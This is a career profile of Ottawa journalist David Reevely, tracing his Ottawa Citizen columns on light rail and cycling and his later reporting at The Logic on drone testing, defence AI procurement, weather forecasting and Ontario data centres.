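# David Reevely: Ottawa journalist, from the Ottawa Citizen to The Logic

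## City hall, Queen's Park and The Canadian Press

David Reevely is a Canadian journalist in Ottawa who reports on the federal government for The Logic, a business and technology newsroom he joined in June 2021. People who follow Canadian policy on artificial intelligence come across his name because he regularly covers subjects including defence, cybersecurity, public services and data centres, where much of that policy turns into contracts and budgets. He previously worked for the Ottawa Citizen, the capital's English-language daily, and then as an editor at The Canadian Press, the national news agency, which supplies its reports to many other outlets.

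Reevely has covered all three levels of Canadian government. Ottawa's city council runs the local roads, buses and light-rail system. The Ontario government, also called "Queen's Park" after the site of its legislature in Toronto, runs health care and schooling, writes the traffic laws and decides what powers its cities have. The federal government handles defence, foreign trade and the national finances, and owns a lot of land in Ottawa. The National Capital Commission (NCC) plans and manages federal land in the region. A rail line built by the city may need federal riverbank land and federal money before construction can start, so a reporter who covers only city council will miss part of the story.

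Reevely was both a reporter and a columnist at the Citizen, and the difference matters for anyone who quotes that work. A reporter sets out what happened and who said what without adding personal opinion, so the opinions in Reevely's news reports belong to the people he interviewed. A columnist writes a regular signed article and may argue a case, sometimes in the first person, so the opinions in his columns are his own.

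### The Ottawa Citizen

The Logic's *David Reevely*, his current employer's staff biography, lists city politics, provincial politics and the federal government's local presence in Ottawa as subjects he covered "at different times" for the Citizen, but gives no years. The Org's *David Reevely*, an unsigned career profile, lists various editorial posts at the Citizen from 2000, degrees from McGill and Carleton, and some teaching of media law at Algonquin College, but cites no sources. The 2000 date is plausible but unconfirmed. The firm dates come from the articles themselves, which show that he was writing a column about city hall for the Citizen in March and June 2016.

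Reevely's column of 24 March 2016 was headlined *The city's plans are perfect and unchangeable right up until the moment they aren't*. A member of the SkyscraperPage forum reposted it that evening in a thread where McC, Mr.Flintstone and colleagues (2016) were already discussing the day's news that the city had moved the route of a planned light-rail line. Reevely asked whether residents should believe city hall when it insists that a plan cannot change.

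His main example was a Unitarian congregation with a church, a daycare and a care home beside the proposed line. The city had agreed with the NCC on a station at Cleary Avenue and Richmond Road, and the route to it cut through the congregation's property. The Unitarians complained for more than a year, bringing a petition and speaking at council committees, but the city turned them down each time. Mayor Jim Watson told them that the line could not float in the air. Then officials announced that they would move it almost entirely off the property. Reevely also cited an earlier reversal, in which the city had ruled out changes to the stretch along the Ottawa River but eventually found a way to make them after the NCC's board kept demanding them.

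The rest of the column is about money. Advocates had pushed for a fourth underground station, near the National Arts Centre, at a cost of $40 million to $50 million, and the city had said it didn't have the money. But the new federal budget offered $1.4 billion for transit in Ontario over three years. Reevely estimated Ottawa's share at about $140 million, assuming that Ontario's cities would divide the money by ridership, as the provinces were to do. Watson had named two uses for it, $60 million for detailed planning of the next phase of light rail and $40 million for a busway extension, which left $40 million with no stated purpose. Reevely asked the city for the list of other transit projects that might qualify, but it could not produce any.

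Reevely concluded from this that when the city calls a plan unchangeable, people should assume it isn't and keep pushing. "The more sneering the rejection, the better your chances," he wrote, and he called this an unhealthy relationship between a government and its citizens.

The two reversals support the first half of that rule, since they show that "impossible" had at least twice meant "unwelcome". The advice to keep pushing has less support, because several of Reevely's other examples are refusals that were not reversed. Persistence failed to get the fourth station into the plan. A costly road to a hospital campus went ahead although he could think of better uses for the money, and so did planning for a $343-million highway widening alongside a new rail line. The column gives no count of how often persistence works. Reevely also quoted Councillor Mark Taylor's more ordinary explanation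 for the Unitarians' success, which was that the city had listened to the neighbours and its engineers had come back with a design that worked. Even if Taylor was right, one can still think that a year of flat refusals was a poor way to reach that design.

The column, written on the day of the announcement, did not mention that the new route required the city to acquire and demolish a small shopping plaza at 747 Richmond Road, which Melissa Murray of the Ottawa West News reported in April. Christina Thompson, who had spent $20,000 to open a consignment and antique store there, called the decision a fait accompli. The local councillor, Jeff Leiper, thought the new alignment was good for residents and the city as a whole, and a transit advocate at the public meeting agreed. But the Unitarians' victory moved part of the burden onto tenants who had far less time to object, as council was to vote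 on 11 May, less than two months after the announcement.

### The cycling column and the reply to it

In late June 2016 Reevely published *Ottawa's bike-friendliness is a lie*. The city and the NCC had claimed for about six years to be serious about cycling, and he tested that claim, starting with his own ride to work. Along some 500 metres of the Laurier Avenue bike lane, which he called the city's marquee piece of cycling infrastructure, he saw a truck turn across a cyclist, who escaped only by braking hard, and then a minivan stop half inside the lane and a passenger throw open a door. At city hall, one loose bolt held the public repair stand to the ground, and its broken pump let the remaining air out of his tire.

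An anecdote about one morning proves little about a city, but most of the column describes other problems for cyclists. The transit agency had dismissed a complaint about a driver who parked a bus in a bike lane. The city had just presented a rebuilt Booth Street with no bike lanes. It had also urged people to visit the ByWard Market, a downtown shopping district, despite a sinkhole nearby, but could not suggest a bicycle route there from the south or the west. The NCC was planning a new crossing at a notoriously unsafe spot, with no provision for bicycles.

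Reevely then compared the roughly $8 million a year Ottawa was spending on cycling with the cost of single road projects: $26.5 million for 2.5 kilometres of Brian Coburn Boulevard and $48 million for 4.5 kilometres of Terry Fox Drive. Both cost a little under $11 million a kilometre, so a year of cycling money would have bought about 750 metres of suburban road. He also pointed to Calgary, which spent more than $12 million a year, and to London, England, whose new mayor had promised to raise cycling spending from $150 million to $300 million in Canadian dollars.

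Reevely's comparison with other cities is weaker than it looks because he did not adjust for population. The 2016 census counted about 934,000 people in Ottawa and 1.24 million in Calgary, which puts Ottawa's spending at about $8.60 a head, modestly less than Calgary's figure of just under $10. London, with nearly nine million people, was spending about twice as much per head as Ottawa before any increase. Reevely's figures for the hospital road are also inconsistent. In March he put it at $50 million for two kilometres, and in June at $60 million for just over one, noting that this included a major overpass. He did not explain the difference, though the city may have revised its estimate. The road costs far more than the cycling budget on either figure, but both figures need checking before they are quoted.

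Reevely gave the city some credit because the Laurier lanes had been hard to install, politically and physically, and Watson had promised to extend them into a longer east-west route. But he wanted concrete and steel between bicycles and cars, and police on bikes to enforce the rules. He also tried to explain behaviour he disliked. Cyclists roll through stop signs to keep their momentum, he argued, because planners put bike routes on side streets with a stop sign every few metres, and they ride on the sidewalk because the city leaves main roads such as Bank Street dangerous.

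The Ottawa cycling blog gobiking.ca praised the column in *Reevely nails it on the head with his article* (2016). A more useful response came from within the Citizen, where Randall Denley's *Let's not overstate the virtues of cycling* (2016) answered both the column and *The biking myths that won't die*, which Reevely had written the same week. Denley, an Ottawa commentator who had once run for the provincial Progressive Conservatives, cited the city's own transportation plan, which showed that bicycles made up about 2.7 per cent of the morning commute and 2 per cent of all-day travel. He concluded that cycling was close to irrelevant as practical transportation. Ontario's Highway Traffic Act treats a bicycle as a vehicle, so cyclists must stop at stop signs, and a driver who rolled through them to spare the brakes would get no sympathy.

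Denley noted that Reevely had explained the rule-breaking without endorsing it, and he accepted that the Laurier lanes were hazardous and that drivers were mostly at fault. But he held that cyclists are responsible for their own safety and that the city should repair its bad roads for everybody before building more bike lanes. His ridership figures do not settle the disagreement, because Reevely could have cited the same 2 per cent share as evidence that people were afraid to ride.

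They disagreed most sharply about who pays for roads. Reevely had written that cyclists' taxes subsidize motorists. Denley called this the most dubious claim, arguing that drivers pay licence fees and gas taxes, cyclists do not, and everyone needs roads for groceries and repair vans. Those fees and fuel taxes went to the provincial and federal governments, while Ontario cities paid for local streets largely from property taxes, with grants from the other two governments. Households pay property tax whether or not they own a car, so cyclists helped pay for streets they used lightly, although they avoided the charges drivers paid. Neither Reevely's column on bike-friendliness nor Denley's reply includes a calculation of which amount was larger.

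### Queen's Park from 400 kilometres away

At some point after his city hall years, Reevely turned to provincial politics. Jordan Timm, who had worked at the Citizen and was managing editor of The Logic when it hired Reevely, gives the fullest description of this change. In a note to staff that The Logic (2021) published on 7 June of that year, Timm wrote that Reevely became "a must-read at Queen's Park" although he worked 400 kilometres from the legislature. A columnist at that distance can still read the bills, budgets and debate transcripts, but loses daily contact with politicians and staff. Timm did not explain how Reevely made up for this, and neither the note nor the staff biography mentions a particular provincial column, so the judgment rests on Timm's word.

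Reevely's remaining subject at the Citizen, the federal government's place in the capital, is also thinly documented. The rail column gives some idea of what the subject involves, since it presents the NCC as able to make the city redraw a route.

Timm's praise for the earlier work was more specific. Reevely had been "the anchor of our City Hall coverage", Timm wrote, with an encyclopedic knowledge of Ottawa's government and finances and a gift for telling readers quickly and clearly how their city was being run. Timm also credited him with mentoring younger reporters. An employer's announcement of a new hire can be expected to be favourable, but this one comes from a colleague who had relied on Reevely's work, and readers can check part of the praise against his 2016 columns. He clearly knew the city's project costs well and which document to ask for, though the unexplained jump in the price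 of the hospital road shows that such fluent work still needs checking.

### The Canadian Press

Reevely moved from the Citizen to The Canadian Press in Ottawa, where he was news editor and then bureau chief. The Logic describes the work as supervising coverage of every aspect of the federal government. The dates are again missing, but Timm remarked that the pandemic had made a tough job harder, so Reevely was in charge for at least part of the period after March 2020.

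A bureau chief decides which announcements and committee hearings to cover, reassigns reporters when the news changes, settles arguments about wording and answers for what goes out. Mistakes can spread further at a wire service than at a single newspaper, because client outlets across the country may run the same text. The stories carry other people's names, so the bureau's output from this period reveals little about Reevely as a writer. Canadian Press stories shouldn't be attributed to him because he ran the office, or read as evidence of his own opinions, as his 2016 writing about leprechauns and bike pumps can be.

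He left to return to reporting and started at The Logic on 21 June 2021. Joanna Smith, a political journalist on Parliament Hill since 2008, also rose from Ottawa news editor to bureau chief. According to Talking Biz News, she too later joined The Logic's Ottawa bureau, to cover trade and relations with the United States.

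## The Ottawa beat at The Logic

The Logic launched in Toronto in 2018 to cover what it calls the innovation economy, meaning technology companies, research and the investment behind them. Reevely joined in 2021. Michael Geist (2022), a University of Ottawa law professor who had subscribed for several years, wrote that the site published one or two new articles a day, that subscriptions started at $299 a year and that nearly everything was available only to subscribers. The Logic also sells advertising, sponsored articles and republishing licences, and lets subscribers give away a few articles a month.

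The paywall changes who reads Reevely's work. In his Citizen columns, he told residents how city hall was spending their taxes. At The Logic, his likeliest readers are executives, investors, lobbyists and officials, who have a professional reason to pay. The Logic names Shopify, RBC, Amazon and the Government of Canada among its readers. That list is marketing and includes no numbers, but it fits the publication's price and subject matter. Some of the officials he writes about can therefore read him at work, while members of the public who follow a link to one of his articles will usually see little more than the headline and a summary.

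The Logic hired Reevely as an Ottawa correspondent when his Twitter biography was "I watch governments for you." In a note to staff, Jordan Timm paired him with Murad Hemmadi, already a reporter there, to cover how the federal government was shaping the innovation economy. The beat is very wide because Ottawa funds companies, regulates them and buys from them.

Most of what Reevely publishes is short news items, which The Logic calls briefings. A typical one, from 25 September 2026, was headlined *The Mounties use more than 1,000 Chinese-made drones*. He also writes full news reports, which have room for background and interviews. In November he wrote one about the heavy water that Canada's Candu nuclear reactors need. Canada no longer makes heavy water, and a single new reactor will require hundreds of tonnes.

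The Logic labels a story "Exclusive" when it believes nobody else has it. On 20 November it published Reevely's exclusive on Dominion Dynamics, a young defence company that had won a $17-million contract to build a drone minehunter for the navy. He also wrote a briefing that day on the company's alliance with other drone suppliers. The Logic runs its long features as "The Big Read". In one from April 2026, Reevely looked at what would become of the Canadarm3, a robotic arm designed for a space station orbiting the moon, after NASA changed its plans and left the arm without a station.

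These labels don't reliably show how he got a story. For example, his report on the Fisheries Department ran as ordinary news, even though it used internal documents that The Logic had obtained.

### The radio-jammer ban

A military drone has to keep working while an enemy tries to drown out its radio signals, so its maker needs to test it against a jammer. Reevely (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Canada’s radio-jammer ban is forcing military drone makers to test in Texas*, that federal law makes such testing almost impossible for Canadian startups.

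The Radiocommunication Act forbids anyone to make, import, own, sell or use a jammer. Jammers are banned because they can stop people from reaching 911 and disrupt the navigation of aircraft, ships and trains, according to *Jammers are Prohibited in Canada* (2025) by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. The ban also covers spoofing, which means sending a drone false signals in place of its operator's. A company that breaks the ban faces a penalty of up to $10 million the first time and up to $15 million after that, which few startups could survive.

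Reevely listed the exceptions as the military and its existing suppliers, the RCMP and prisons. ISED describes a narrower exception for suppliers, which covers work under a contract to provide jammers or jamming services to an exempt body. That body must supervise any use of the device. Some exemption orders also cover companies bidding for such a contract. But a drone maker usually sells drones rather than jammers, so even a contract with the Canadian Forces might not allow it to use a jammer.

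A Canadian company can't lawfully use a jammer to test its own drone, but the military's exemption is much broader. Canada Gazette's *Radiocommunication Act Exemption Order (Jammers — Department of National Defence and Canadian Forces)* (2024) extends it to members of foreign forces who are in Canada under an international arrangement, if they need a jammer for their duties or training and work under supervision.

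Reevely's main example is Sentinel R&D, a company in Hamilton, Ontario, that makes small fixed-wing drones for reconnaissance and for attacks in which the drone destroys itself. A year earlier it had hoped to supply Ukraine. By October it was selling drones to Ukrainian forces and had a deal to build designs from Ukraine's Airlogix in Canada. Its chief executive, Kath Intson, told Reevely that Sentinel had run tests in Texas only a few weeks before, and that it looked to the United States and Ukraine as partners for tests against countermeasures. Intson thought Canada would produce nothing effective in combat until companies could test against jamming.

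Any reader can check the law, but the account of the trip to Texas comes from Intson, whom Reevely interviewed at an exhibition at Area X.O, a testing site for autonomous vehicles in Ottawa. Intson runs the company and knows where it tests, but also has a commercial interest in looser rules. The claim that the law forces companies abroad is stronger for Texas than for Ukraine, where Sentinel would have a good reason to test even if Canada lifted the ban, because its customers are fighting there.

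The summary at the top of the article also applies "almost impossible" to devices that could stop drones, but the government has given some makers of those devices a place to test them. ISED's *Counter drone prototypes undergo real world testing at IDEaS Sandbox* describes a federal programme that brings companies to a military research centre at Suffield, in southeastern Alberta, to try out signal jamming, lasers and bullets on target drones that the programme supplies. The programme helps these companies much more than it helps Sentinel, which wants to keep its drones flying.

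Still, Suffield shows that Canada can allow jamming on a remote site without rewriting the Act. Reevely reported that the Canadian Forces were considering test sites under the military's exemption. Intson pointed to a range in Latvia as a possible model, probably the Sēlija range. According to the UK Defence Journal, a political decision allows that range to operate outside the usual limits on airspace and electronic-warfare testing. A Canadian minister can already exempt particular bodies by order, for purposes such as national security. How much a new site would help Sentinel depends on whether companies without a military contract could use it, and how often.

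### The Fisheries Department's missing fund

Two months earlier, Reevely had written about the opposite problem at the Fisheries Department, which was free to test inventions but had less and less money to do it. Reevely (2026), in *The Fisheries Department is losing its ability to back maritime innovations*, drew on a note that officials wrote in May for Paul MacKinnon, the deputy minister and the department's top permanent official. MacKinnon was about to meet Atlantic Canadian members of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for growing technology companies. Reevely does not say how The Logic obtained the note.

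The Department of Fisheries and Oceans works in the Arctic and the deep sea, where few companies can afford to send a prototype. According to the note, it had lost two sources of money for trials. One was the "departmental results fund", an internal budget that, according to other departmental documents, had supported tests of lighted navigation buoys and research towards a new digital map of fishing areas. The other was money for work with Innovative Solutions Canada, a federal programme that helps smaller companies get their products tested and used by the government. Staff who wanted to try something new now had to find the money in their own budgets. The officials listed other obstacles: it was hard to match an inventor with the right part of the department, tests at sea carried risk, and every trial took ships and people away from their main work.

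An internal note like this is better evidence than a company's complaint, because the officials were telling their own boss something unflattering. But a department spokesperson, Naomi Librach, disputed it, telling Reevely that the results fund had not disappeared and was now called the "deputy minister's reserve". She acknowledged that the department already had a reserve by that name, and that it had no fixed amount.

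That concession greatly weakens the denial. If the department folded a fund for experiments into an existing reserve with no set size, the experiments may get some money or none. Reevely gives no dollar amount for the old fund or the reserve, so a reader can't tell whether the department lost a large programme or a small one. The officials wrote that the funding had "eroded", which is safer to quote than the claim in the summary above the article that cuts and operating demands "gutted" the department's capacity to experiment.

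The article's most memorable case, a different kind of failure, involves MarineLabs, a Victoria company that uses its own sensors to forecast wind, waves and fog for ships coming into port. The Canadian Coast Guard, then still part of the Fisheries Department, tested 42 of them along the Pacific and Atlantic coasts through Innovative Solutions Canada. Scott Beatty, the company's founder, called the trial a success. But the coast guard could not find a programme that required the sensors and asked MarineLabs to take them all down. The company went looking for customers in the United States and elsewhere.

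In this case the government found the means to run a test. The problem was procurement, which restoring the results fund would not have fixed. Beatty described the department's procurement as slow, opaque and reluctant to buy anything new. He is a disappointed supplier, and one success by his own account does not prove that the coast guard needed the product. In response, the department pointed to its sea drones, buoys and seafloor platforms, and to a satellite programme that finds ships hiding their positions.

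Beatty also told Reevely that many ocean startups had turned towards defence because the money was there. MarineLabs was hearing from the coast guard again now that the coast guard was part of the Department of National Defence, though nothing concrete had come of it. However, a startup that moves from whale-related work to defence may run into the jammer ban, which can make its product harder to test.

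### The range of the beat, and who covers AI

Long reports like these are a small part of Reevely's output. In a sample of 40 items from four periods between April and late October 2026, 33 were briefings and seven were longer pieces. The last ten items in the sample, nine of them briefings, appeared over four days.

Three of the 40 headlines name AI. In April The Logic ran his briefings on Environment Canada's plan to use AI in weather forecasting and on an Anthropic model that had found thousands of security holes in common software. The third, from October, covered an investment in Solink, which sells AI-driven surveillance cameras. In August The Logic also published his report on Ontario's plan to charge more for power used by new data centres, which AI depends on.

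Reevely covered drones more often than AI, with six items on companies that make them, police who fly them or weapons that shoot them down. Other items cover satellites, Bell's wireless towers, nuclear power, the Port of Churchill in Manitoba and the cost of Alto, a proposed passenger railway. In September he wrote two briefings on the labour minister's power to order strikers back to work. The Logic lists two items within three days of each other in late October, one on a uranium company's complaint about reactor policy and the other on a plan to share resource revenue with First Nations.

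The sample is not random. The August items include several companies' quarterly results, and the late October ones come just before a federal budget. Some of his articles also discuss AI without mentioning it in the headline. In the Fisheries article, for example, Dana O'Born of the Council of Canadian Innovators told Reevely that the department could become an important user of AI for analysing ocean temperatures and whale movements. Four in 40 is a fair estimate of how often AI or its data centres are his main subject in these months, but it is probably too low for how often AI comes up at all. One of ten further items, from mid-November, is also about AI data centres and covers Telus pulling out of two projects in Vancouver.

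His colleagues cover most AI policy. *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says* (Hemmadi, 2025) covers Evan Solomon's first speech as AI minister, in which he promised to worry less about regulation and to support Canadian companies with funding and contracts. The national strategy came a year later. *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026) reports the government's forecast of almost $200 billion in extra economic output by 2031 and its goal of raising business use of AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. The article also reports $50 million to expand the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluates AI models.

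Catherine McIntyre, who contributed to that report, covered the federal government's $1.6-billion investment in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds generative AI. She reported on the Conservatives' challenge to the investment in early November 2026. Later that month, The Logic reported that MPs grilled Patrick Pichette, a former Google finance chief, over his ties to the company. Data centre coverage is also shared, with Meghan Potkins reporting on the giant ones planned for Alberta.

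Reevely is therefore not The Logic's main reporter on AI policy, and Hemmadi, Laura Osman and McIntyre are better starting points for following Canada's AI legislation or subsidies. His beat overlaps with theirs most directly in procurement. In the strategy, the government promises to act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology companies, buying early so that they can cite the sale when seeking customers abroad. Hemmadi and Osman noted that earlier attempts had failed, and that Ottawa gutted the last such programme in February 2024 after departments kept missing their spending obligations. The 42 sensors that MarineLabs had to take down show how a sale can fall through inside a single department, even after a trial that the seller considered a success.

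## How artificial intelligence entered his reporting

More than two years before the Fisheries article, Reevely had found that the military's dealings with AI companies showed the same gap between testing a product and buying it. Reevely (2023) reported in *Canada finalizing new artificial intelligence strategy for defence*, published on 5 December, that the Department of National Defence was finishing a plan for using AI in the Canadian Forces. The exclusive was part 11 of "Canada's AI Advantage", The Logic's series on how Canadian companies, investors and workers could gain from the country's early lead in the technology. He had worked at The Logic for almost two and a half years by then, so it may not have been his first article on AI.

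Bill Blair, then the defence minister, gave the news in a written statement answering The Logic's questions. He thought AI could help the Forces analyse information, make decisions faster and allocate resources, and he named logistics, surveillance and training among its uses. The strategy would also keep Canada's systems compatible with its allies'. The Logic had asked how the Forces use AI, but the passages Reevely quotes are all about what it can or will do.

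Reevely then turned to a use that Blair had left out. Eliot Pence, a Canadian who had led international business development at the American drone and military AI maker Anduril, described swarms of drones overwhelming a defender's jamming and radar. Pence called this "autonomous, attritable mass", with "attritable" meaning that losing a few drones doesn't matter much. Reevely explained it with an example of ten drones. A person gives the swarm a target and broad instructions, and the drones use algorithmic rules to work out how to follow them. If the defenders shoot down one, five or even nine, the rest decide for themselves how to react.

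Canada officially opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons. Reevely noted that Pence's swarms wouldn't necessarily count as such if humans assigned the targets. But a few lines earlier, he had explained "autonomous" as including the ability to change course "or even objectives" when circumstances change. A drone that can change its objective might attack something nobody assigned to it. Whether the swarms are compatible with Canada's position depends on which description is right, and Reevely did not ask Pence, at least in print.

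Michael Smith made a more modest case. Smith was chief operating officer of One9, a venture capital fund for dual-use (military and civilian) technology, and a reservist who had advised on air force targeting as a military lawyer. He expected the greatest early benefits in logistics and decision-making. For example, software could estimate how many rounds a gun had fired and alert the armourer when the barrel needed inspection. It could also draft orders, or monitor a video feed and alert the operator only when something relevant happened.

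Reevely doubted that AI could do as well at predicting what particular people would do in an international crisis. He cited a British-funded review of wargaming that had found few real cases in which AI demonstrably helped.

### A trial with no sale at the end

National Defence had already used IDEaS, the programme behind the counter-drone trials at Suffield, to look for a video monitor like the one Smith described. IDEaS gives companies a military problem and funds the most promising solutions through several stages of development. Ecopia AI, a Toronto company whose software usually turns aerial pictures into maps, got as far as a $5.8-million "test drive". The company declined to discuss military uses.

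National Defence's own staff had observed that IDEaS, unlike similar allied programmes, has no final stage in which the military buys the product. After a successful trial, a company that wants a sale must go through the regular procurement system.

Daniel Araya, who studies AI governance at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, told Reevely that Canada had built its military procurement system for "bullets, tanks, hardware" and not for software that changes quickly. Reevely added that new helicopters had taken 25 years, the search for new fighter jets was in its thirteenth year, and an upgrade of infantry radios begun in 2005 was still unfinished. These examples show that the system is slow to buy hardware too, which is a broader and perhaps more serious complaint than Araya's.

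Blair replied that the government had cut some steps and raised the threshold for outside oversight of purchases to $7.5 million. A contract the size of Ecopia's trial would fall below that threshold, so the change could help small AI suppliers, but it would not create the missing stage.

Araya also wanted Canada to pick a specialty, such as Arctic surveillance, and become good enough at it to supply its allies. He admired In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment agency that the American government set up in 1999 to find useful security technology and bring its developers closer to the people who would use it.

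### What Reevely asserted himself

Reevely drew several conclusions of his own in this article, although it was a news report and not a column. He wrote that Canada's military "badly lags both its allies and potential adversaries" in adopting AI, and that a force without AI would struggle against one that had it. He also wrote that catching up would require Canada to rethink what it buys, how it buys it and what its military is for. These judgments are Reevely's, so attributing them to Blair would be inaccurate.

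The claim about lagging is plausible, but Reevely gave no ranking, spending figures or example of an AI system in service with an allied force. His sources agreed with him, and two had a commercial reason to. Pence was by then a venture capitalist and an executive at Cambium, which hoped to sell advanced materials for military hardware, and Smith's fund invested in the sector. Reevely disclosed both connections but quoted nobody who thought the military should adopt AI more slowly.

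That choice of sources helps explain why the article says so little about safety. Apart from the sentence on autonomous weapons, safety comes up in Blair's promise of "responsible development and use" and in Araya's remark that Canada must be able to justify its use of the military on ethical terms. Araya was concerned with how to win over technology workers who dislike building weapons. Reevely didn't discuss how often a system that identifies people on video might pick the wrong person, or who would be responsible for the mistake. The Logic had covered the movement behind fears of AI in another part of the series, so readers of the whole series got more of the case for caution.

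### The strategy three months later

Blair launched the strategy on 7 March 2024 at a defence conference in Ottawa. The strategy was meant to help the military and its civilian department become "AI-enabled by 2030", according to the Department of National Defence's *Minister Blair announces investments in Canadian innovation and launches Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024).

The strategy largely supports Reevely's view of the military's weakness. The Department of National Defence (2024) conceded in it that it was "not yet positioned" to take advantage of AI. Each command was pursuing AI independently, skills varied widely and nobody had drawn up a roadmap. The department also wrote that allies were moving ahead rapidly, but it didn't measure the gap between them and Canada, so "badly" is Reevely's own assessment.

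The military was further along in predicting maintenance needs than readers of the 2023 article might have guessed. In 2018 the navy had asked defence researchers whether sensor data could be used to predict breakdowns aboard its ships. The researchers took three years of readings from four systems, including the diesel engines and gearbox, and labelled each stretch of data as normal or as leading up to a failure. They then trained neural networks to spot the anomalies that came before a breakdown. In the first results, the networks could predict the need for a repair up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time. They also raised false alarms, but the department didn't give the rate, which matters because a crew that keeps inspecting healthy engines will soon stop trusting the software.

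The department devoted one of the strategy's five lines of effort to ethics, safety and trust. It promised to use AI to support human decisions, not replace them, and warned that a model trained on past data may reproduce the data's biases or miss a rare but serious event. Staff must always weigh AI's outputs against expert human judgment. This is much harder to require for Pence's ten drones than for engine repairs, because a person can approve the target beforehand but can't review each adjustment the surviving drones make in flight.

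These commitments alone are not evidence that anyone has kept them. The 2030 goal is also hard to test because the vision statement doesn't define "AI-enabled" by a number or minimum capability. The department left responsibilities and deadlines to a later directive.

In the 2023 article, Reevely described a defence budget that was "not large" and faced cuts, but by January 2026 he was reporting a surge in military spending, including a federal pledge of $560 million that fiscal year for the Forces' digital technologies. His view of procurement had barely changed. Reevely (2026), in *Defence tech startups want to change the way Canada equips its military*, wrote in his own voice that even programmes designed to nurture new military technology "don't work very well". Jeffrey Collins, a political scientist who has written a book on Canadian defence procurement, told him that Ottawa used the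 same model whether it was buying a Toyota Corolla or a tank. Reevely also discussed a 2024 military concept paper on linking sensors, commanders and autonomous devices, but didn't mention the AI strategy or its deadline.

### From source to contractor

Pence, who had complained in 2023 that the military was "asleep at the wheel", later founded a company to supply it. Reevely (2025) covered its October 2025 launch in *Defence startup Dominion Dynamics launches with initial $4M capital raise*. Three months later, Reevely (2026) reported in *Defence tech upstart Dominion Dynamics takes aim at the U.S. giants* that Dominion had $21 million from investors but no contracts.

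Pence planned to build equipment first and then persuade the military to want it, an approach Reevely had described in 2023 as Anduril's answer to slow procurement. The first product was AuraNet, a system that lets the Canadian Rangers, reservists who patrol the North, send texts, pictures and sensor readings to headquarters. Pence still talked about "attritable mass", and Reevely again asked readers to imagine swarms of drones. In July, Axios' *Dominion raises $100M as Canada turns inward for defense* (2026) covered a much larger funding round, intended partly for an uncrewed aircraft called Scout.

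On 20 November, Reevely published an exclusive on Dominion's $17-million navy contract, which The Logic called the company's first big Canadian contract. Defence Minister David McGuinty announced the contract two weeks later. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa chooses Canadian firm for $17M contract to develop marine drone* (2026) confirmed the amount and Pence's position as founder and chief executive, and added that the department expected a working prototype by October 2027.

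The vessel, named Desolation after a sound in British Columbia, will survey the seabed and look for mines while crewed ships stay out of danger. This is very different from a swarm that attacks a target. Accounts differ on how independent the vessel will be. McGuinty described a remotely controlled drone, while MarineLink's *$17m USV Contract Signed for Canadian Navy* (2026) described an autonomous one that uses AuraNet. A drone that a sailor steers raises fewer questions about AI than one that plans its own search, though either may use AI to recognise a mine.

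According to MarineLink, the government also has options on three more systems, which could raise the contract's value to $67.3 million. These options let the navy buy more if the first system works, and a company leaving an IDEaS trial has no such options. But they don't oblige the government to buy anything, and one contract doesn't show that Ottawa has fixed procurement.

Given the contract, readers of the 2023 article should know that Pence, who called for cheap autonomous drones, later went into business selling uncrewed vehicles to the Canadian government. His criticism of the military may still have been right, and Dominion didn't exist when he made it.

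### Software holes and weather forecasts

In 2026, Reevely often covered AI in response to announcements by others. On 8 April, The Logic ran his briefing on security holes found by Claude Mythos, a model from the American AI developer Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *Latest Anthropic AI model finds cracks in software defenses* (2026) reported that the model had exposed thousands of flaws for which no fix existed. Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public at that point.

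The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, got access instead. One of the flaws had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mythos also turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

Restricting access gives software makers time to repair their products before criminals have a similar tool. It also lets a private company decide who can look for security flaws first. The policy question for a government like Canada's is how to protect agencies, hospitals and power companies that don't have access and must wait for suppliers to send them fixes.

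Two days later Reevely wrote a briefing on Environment Canada's plan to use AI in its forecasts. He had already interviewed Jim Abraham, who led an expert panel on the future of the national weather service, for *An AI-assisted weather service could guard Canada against disasters—and the U.S* (Reevely, 2025). The panel warned that a purely AI-based model, which learns from past weather, might miss a calamity when heat or rain exceeds anything on record. AI could supplement physics-based models but not fully replace them. Abraham wanted AI to take over more of the ordinary forecasting so that experts could concentrate on dangerous extremes, and to combine weather with other data, such as where water collects after heavy rain.

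The government chose a mixture of AI and physics-based forecasting. AI improves the prediction of future conditions, and the physics-based model adds local factors such as wind, temperature and precipitation, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canada to launch hybrid AI weather model to strengthen forecasting* (2026). The department told The Canadian Press that the older, physics-based model keeps small-scale details that AI tends to miss (*Environment Canada to use AI in new weather forecasting model*, 2026). The system was running by May.

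The panel was worried about a different problem from small-scale detail. If the AI misjudges an unprecedented heat wave across half the country, accurate local winds may not correct the forecast. The hybrid will need to be judged on rare disasters, because good average scores could hide a failure there. The panel also warned that combining the two kinds of model takes a lot of resources, and that American cuts threatened a partner whose data and research Canada uses. Abraham separately said that having its own weather data and forecasts is a sovereignty issue for Canada, because weather affects the North and the waterways it manages jointly with the United States.

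### Ontario's terms for data centres

Reevely's report of 13 August on data centres drew on both of his old beats, Queen's Park and city hall. Premier Doug Ford had released a draft "playbook" for companies that want to build data centres in Ontario. Reevely (2026) explained in *Ontario to charge new data centres more for power* that the province would offer no subsidies and would demand local benefits such as apprenticeships, roads or improvements to the power grid. It would encourage developers to supply their own electricity and would charge those who used the public grid more than other industrial customers.

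Applications to connect data centres already totalled 10,000 megawatts. Ontario's demand had recently peaked at around 25,000, so connecting them all could add about 40 per cent to that peak. Companies often build less than they apply for, and Ford said the province would choose only a few applications. But the total explains why the plan centred on power. If the province has to expand the grid for data centres, somebody must pay for it, and households will resent it if the cost falls on them.

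Oakville, a suburb of Toronto, had just passed a one-year moratorium on data centre approvals, and neighbouring Mississauga was preparing one. Reevely explained that Ontario's planning law lets municipalities impose such freezes only temporarily, while they study a new use of land. He also described Ford as veering between calling data centres vital and boasting about how hard they would be to build, and supported this with quotations of Ford doing each.

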